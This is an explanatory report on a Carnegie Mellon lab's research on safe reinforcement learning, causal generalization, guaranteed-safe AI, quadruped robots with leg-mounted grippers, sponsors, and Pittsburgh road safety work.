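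In the experiments, the researchers searched for disturbances that would maximize either the cost or the reward. Maximizing the reward was very effective at causing harm, because it pushed the policy toward tempting behavior. In a task where a simulated car had to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit, the average cost was 0.16 with clean observations and 184 with altered ones. The reward rose from 561 to 625, so someone monitoring only the reward would have thought the car was doing better. Other safe learning algorithms, including the lab's own CVPO, had the same weakness.

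To fix this, the researchers trained the policy on these harmful disturbances, gradually making them stronger. In the same task, this cut the cost under attack to 0.04 or less and lowered the reward with clean observations by about 10%. Training with random noise left the cost at 184. In a task where the car drove in a circle, one version of the method cut the cost under the reward-raising attack from 89 to 1.7, but the car lost 39% of its normal reward. The researchers warned that this training could be too expensive for real robots and unstable in more complex problems.

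### Generalizing by learning causes

A policy can also fail in a new setting because it has learned a coincidence. If the key is always in the same row as the door during training, the policy may learn to rely on the row and fail when the key is in a different one. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRADER, a method meant to prevent this by working out what causes what.

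GRADER describes a situation as a set of variables, such as the position of the key and whether the door is open. It uses statistical tests to decide which variables and actions affect each variable at the next moment, and records the results as arrows in a causal graph. It then trains a model that predicts each variable from its causes alone. To choose an action, it runs many random sequences of actions through the model and takes the first action of the best sequence. The outcome provides more data for the tests. This cycle matters because random behavior rarely reaches informative situations, such as carrying the key to the door, which the system must do to discover that the key opens it.

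The researchers designed tasks of three kinds, stacking objects, unlocking doors, and arranging a crash between a pedestrian and an automated vehicle, the last of which is a form of scenario generation. They tested each in the training setting, in a setting where a coincidence from training no longer held, and in one with more objects than in training. The table gives GRADER's score, with the best competing method's score in parentheses.

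| Task | Same as training | Coincidence removed | More objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 95.6 (97.2) | 97.6 (88.8) | 93.7 (76.2) |
| Unlocking | 64.2 (67.1) | 61.4 (33.6) | 82.1 (53.6) |
| Crash | 91.5 (68.9) | 84.3 (56.8) | 84.7 (37.1) |

GRADER did best in all six unfamiliar settings but in only one of the three familiar ones, so its advantage was mainly in generalization. When the researchers changed the graph to connect every variable to every other, GRADER's score in the crash task with an extra pedestrian fell from 84.7 to 42.0.

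The researchers built these small artificial worlds to require causal reasoning. GRADER received the true variables directly instead of extracting them from camera images, and the method becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. According to the CMU Safe AI Lab, Haohong Lin, who co-wrote the GRADER paper, has since applied causal reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

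### Proof instead of statistics

Zhao also endorsed a much stricter standard of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper he wrote with 16 others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. It proposed that developers provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. For a car, the specification might include traffic laws and a ban on causing physical harm.

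One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They added that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The reply is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

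Most of the lab's methods don't meet this standard. CVPO and the Constrained Decision Transformer learn from samples, and the evidence for their safety is an average over simulated runs. Arief and colleagues' upper bound on crash probability comes closer, since it is a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions. The position paper also applies its criticism of testing to automated vehicles. A million safe miles suggest a low failure rate only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they get used to them, which Zhao's dissertation had assumed would not happen.

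## Who has funded the lab and worked with it, and how did it come to robots and medicine?

The lab's early sponsors paid mainly for research on driving. From February 2019 to January 2022, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $288,361 on a CMU project about rare but catastrophic failures of automated vehicles. NSF's record doesn't list an investigator, but the project was very probably Zhao's, because it combined unsupervised learning with rare-event analysis, the two methods at the center of his 2019 slides.

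NSF then gave Zhao a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career researchers, which ran from June 2021 to May 2026. According to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, he proposed to develop ways of evaluating deep learning systems (such as a pedestrian detector), reinforcement learning systems (such as a driving policy), and larger systems made of several modules (such as a complete automated vehicle). He planned to try the methods on the sensing and decision-making of real machines. The award extended his work on rare failures beyond vehicles to other risky uses of AI, including medical treatment. A copy of NSF's record leaves the amount blank.

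The US Department of Transportation paid for a study of Pittsburgh's roads through its program for university research centers. The study's final report, *Labeling Roads with Different Types of Automated Driving Functional Requirements* (2020), proposed a way to decide which streets are too difficult for a given automated vehicle. Zhao and five contributors used Argoverse, a public dataset recorded by cars with cameras and laser sensors. They placed every detected vehicle on a city map and described each traffic scene by the speed and direction of movement at each point. Software then grouped similar scenes, and the number of groups became the street's risk level. A prototype website displayed the results as a heat map.

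This number measures how varied the traffic is, and the report doesn't compare it with crash records. A street that the cars recorded more often could also look riskier than an identical street with fewer recordings, because the grouping method, a Dirichlet process, doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Before the method takes the content of the scenes into account, the chance that the nth scene starts a new group is α/(α + n − 1), where α is a setting. If α is 1, the expected number of groups is about 5 after 100 scenes and 7.5 after 1,000.

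### Company projects and lists of partners

Zhao's slides from 2019 and 2020 list seven projects then under way, five of them for companies. They don't give any sums.

| Sponsor | Subject | Zhao's role |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Provable methods of evaluating automated vehicles | Lead |
| Bosch | Tools for labeling data and checking the labels | Lead |
| Toyota | Extracting traffic primitives from driving data | Lead |
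| Toyota | A vehicle to play the other car in tests | Co-lead |
| Denso | A platform for storing and checking driving data | Lead |
| Traffic21 | A database of driving scenarios for a smart city | Lead |
| Mobility21 | Labeling Pittsburgh's roads | Lead |

The last two sponsors were part of CMU. Mobility21 was its federally funded transportation center, and Traffic21 is an institute that opened in 2010 with seed money from the Henry L. Hillman Foundation, according to Traffic21's *Our Vision*.

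Zhao's biographies also list a Ford University Collaboration Award, a Carnegie-Bosch Research Award, a Qualcomm Innovation Award, and fellowship awards from Adobe, Bosch and Toyota. They don't give the amounts or identify the research the awards supported.

The biographies also list partners. The older one, at the CMU Robotics Institute, includes Google Brain, Amazon, Ford, Uber, IBM, Adobe, Bosch, Toyota and Rolls-Royce. The newer one, on CPS-VO, drops Adobe, replaces Google Brain with Google DeepMind, and adds Microsoft and two hospital systems, the Cleveland Clinic and the Mayo Clinic. Neither biography describes what any partner did or paid, so a partner's role could have been anything from sponsoring a large project to attending a few meetings.

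The lists are also incomplete. Neither includes Denso, which sponsored a project, or the chipmaker Nvidia, whose researchers wrote a paper with the lab. Nvidia's *Research Labs* page credits that paper to Wenhao Ding, Tong Che, Zhao and Marco Pavone. The paper is about reward-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the user requests a level of reward, as with the lab's Constrained Decision Transformer.

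### Google DeepMind and the first robot

Zhao visited Google DeepMind's robotics team during 2022 and 2023. In March 2024, the lab released *LocoMan* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a robot of its own. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and two from the University of Washington co-wrote it. Google DeepMind also gave the project an unrestricted grant, which isn't tied to a particular result. The visit may have led to this collaboration, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

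The paper also acknowledges Zhao's CAREER award, so money for research on evaluating AI helped fund work on a robot. The paper tests what the robot can do but doesn't estimate how often it would cause harm.

LocoMan lets a four-legged robot pick things up. Without an arm, such a robot can push a box or press a button but can't grasp anything. An arm on its back can grasp objects, but it adds weight and keeps the robot out of low spaces. Lin and colleagues instead attached a small arm with a gripper to each front leg of a Unitree Go1, a commercial robot about the size of a dog. Each arm weighs 147 grams, about 1.2% of the robot's weight, and costs $370 in materials.

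A gripper needs six joints to reach a point from any direction, three for its position and three for its orientation. The Go1's leg already has three, which serve as a shoulder and elbow, and the new arm adds three more as a wrist. When the robot walks, the arm folds against the leg.

The robot moves in response to a person's commands, as follows:

1. The operator uses a joystick, or wears plastic shells on the hands and torso that cameras can track.
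2. The software converts the command into target positions for the robot's torso, feet and grippers.
3. A controller calculates the joint angles that would reach those targets, dealing with the most important target first.
4. It then calculates the force each joint needs, taking into account the robot's weight and the grip of its feet on the floor.
5. A faster controller adjusts each joint 2,000 times a second.

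The third step is needed because the targets can conflict. If the robot reaches too far with its gripper, for example, its torso may tip. When one gripper is in use, the order of priority is the torso's position, the torso's orientation, the gripper's position and finally the gripper's orientation. For target number i, the controller calculates

qᵢ = qᵢ₋₁ + Jᵢ* [x̄ᵢ − xᵢ − Jᵢ(qᵢ₋₁ − q)]

Here q is the robot's current posture, and qᵢ₋₁ is the posture that serves all the more important targets. The target value is x̄ᵢ and the current value is xᵢ. Jᵢ converts a small change of posture into a change in that value, so the bracketed expression is the error that would remain after the earlier adjustments. Jᵢ* converts this error back into a change of posture, using only movements that don't disturb the more important targets. In a simplified case, the torso's height might depend on the sum of two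 joint angles. If the gripper needs one angle to increase by 5 degrees, the controller decreases the other by 5 degrees and the torso stays at the same height.

The arms doubled the volume that one front limb could reach, from 0.34 to 0.68 cubic meters. When the gripper followed a set path while the torso moved, its average error was 1.89 millimeters in position and about 2.7 degrees in orientation. Lin and colleagues compared this with an error of 57 millimeters for another group's learned controller, which moved a robot's foot. But they calculated LocoMan's error from the robot's own estimate of where its gripper was, so a mistake in that estimate wouldn't appear in the result.

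Under human control, LocoMan opened a drawer and a cabinet door, plugged in a charger, and poured liquid from one cup into another. It crawled through a space 25 centimeters high to fetch an object from a 9-centimeter gap. It also stood on its hind legs and hoisted a basket with a rope. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The robot was a laboratory prototype that received its commands by cable from a desktop computer.

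### Teaching the robot with human demonstrations

*Human2LocoMan* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the next project, taught LocoMan to do household tasks on its own through imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Four of the coauthors worked at Google DeepMind and three at the Bosch Center for AI, making it the lab's best-documented collaboration with Bosch.

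Demonstrations on a robot are slow to collect because someone has to steer it through every task. People can do the same tasks with their own hands much faster, but their bodies are very different from a four-legged robot's. The researchers therefore learned as much as possible from human demonstrations, then corrected for the difference with a small amount of robot data.

They recorded both kinds of demonstration with an Apple Vision Pro headset. In the human recordings, the wearer simply did the task while the headset tracked their head and hands. In the robot recordings, the wearer's wrists steered the grippers, the distance between their fingertips opened and closed them, and, in one-handed tasks, their head steered the robot's torso. For each position, the system used the rule

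robot's target = robot's start + α × (person's position − person's start)

With a scaling factor of 0.5, for example, moving a hand 20 centimeters would move the gripper 10 centimeters. If a target would make the robot hit itself or bend a joint too far, the controller kept the previous target. This check protected the robot but didn't prevent it from hitting a person.

The researchers then trained a transformer called MXT, which has three parts. The first converts camera images and body positions into a common internal format, the second selects an action, and the third converts that action into movements. They trained MXT on the human demonstrations first, then kept the middle part, replaced the other two with new ones for the robot, and continued training on robot demonstrations. In both stages, MXT learned to predict the demonstrator's next movements as closely as possible. Unlike the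 lab's safe reinforcement learning, this training had no separate signal for danger.

The researchers tested the robot on six tasks and compared MXT with HIT, an existing imitation-learning method. They ran 24 trials per task with familiar objects or conditions and 12 with unfamiliar ones. The table gives the success rates for the smaller of two sets of robot data, with the rate for unfamiliar trials after the slash.

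| Task | HIT | MXT without human data | MXT with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting toys in a basket, one gripper | 54% / 42% | 71% / 33% | 92% / 83% |
| Putting toys in a basket, two grippers | 46% / 42% | 67% / 42% | 83% / 83% |
| Arranging shoes, one gripper | 88% / 75% | 88% / 17% | 83% / 75% |
| Arranging shoes, two grippers | 67% / 25% | 67% / 33% | 79% / 58% |
| Scooping cat litter | 58% / 17% | 63% / 17% | 88% / 25% |
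| Pouring a ball between cups | 58% / 17% | 75% / 33% | 83% / 58% |

Across the six tasks, human data raised MXT's average success rate from 72% to 85% in familiar trials and from 29% to 64% in unfamiliar ones. Without human data, MXT did worse than HIT in the unfamiliar trials, so its advantage there came more from the human demonstrations than from the network's design.

The human demonstrations included every toy in the test, so an "unfamiliar" toy was missing only from the robot demonstrations. The toy results therefore show that MXT could transfer what it had learned about an object from a person to a robot, but not that it could handle a toy it had never seen. Each task had only 12 trials with unfamiliar toys, so a single success or failure changes the rate by about 8 percentage points.

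Niu and colleagues reported that human data produced consistently better performance with half as much robot data. This was true on average, but not for scooping. With the smaller set of robot data plus human data, MXT succeeded in 64% of unfamiliar trials, compared with 51% with the larger set alone. For scooping, the rates were 25% and 42%. Their project page also shows MXT succeeding in five of five attempts with human data and two minutes of robot data, compared with two of five with four minutes of robot data alone.

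The researchers released the code, hardware designs and data, so other groups can build on the system. It remains a research prototype, and its success rates are too low for unsupervised work in a home.

The newer *LocoTouch* is about four-legged robots that use touch sensors while carrying objects. Its name and subject suggest that it came from the same group. *TactileStep* (2026), a paper by other researchers on touch sensors in the soles of humanoid robots, cites it. In *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, Zhang and Corcodel (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a four-legged robot stand on two legs and handle objects. Yuyou Zhang is probably the lab's doctoral student of that name, but Zhao isn't an author, and Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory published the paper.

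### Medicine

The lab's medical work is harder to assess than its robotics. Zhao's newer biography on CPS-VO lists autonomous surgical robots among his subjects and names the two hospital partners, but doesn't describe a project with either. His CAREER award also covered medical treatment, so the interest in medicine dates from 2021 at the latest.

The other evidence is the CMU Safe AI Lab's member list. Among the students, Yuyou Zhang works on robots for acute care (short-term treatment of severe illness or injury), William Jongwon Han works on the human digital twin, and Sameer Bharadwaj, a master's student, works on AI for healthcare. These descriptions indicate that research is under way, but they don't establish that a hospital has used any of the lab's systems on patients.

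### Pittsburgh's streets and work with governments

The lab returned to road safety with its largest project with a published budget. In October 2024, Carnegie Mellon University announced that the US Department of Transportation had awarded $1.3 million to the City of Pittsburgh, in partnership with Zhao. The money was for a road safety audit, a manual for designing safer streets, some quickly built improvements, and a program of local safety ambassadors, so only part of it can have been for the lab's research. The announcement doesn't give the lab's share.

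Zhao's task was to find the intersections most dangerous to drivers and pedestrians, then help city officials test new designs. He planned to use large language models to collect data, run simulations and analyze the results, which he said would make it easier to include rare events and vulnerable road users. The team also planned to use SafeBench, the lab's platform for testing driving policies in dangerous situations. It would need some adaptation, because its published tests compared policies on given roads and the city wanted to compare road designs.

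The project was meant to inform safety improvements by the end of 2026. Carnegie Mellon's mechanical engineering department still described Zhao's part as future work in its Spring 2025 magazine. Neither account identifies a street that the city had changed because of the lab's analysis.

Zhao's newer biography also says he works with governments on standards and infrastructure for "intelligent autonomy" in the United States and Rwanda, where CMU has a campus. It doesn't name a standard, an agency or a date, so it is unclear whether either country has adopted anything from this work.
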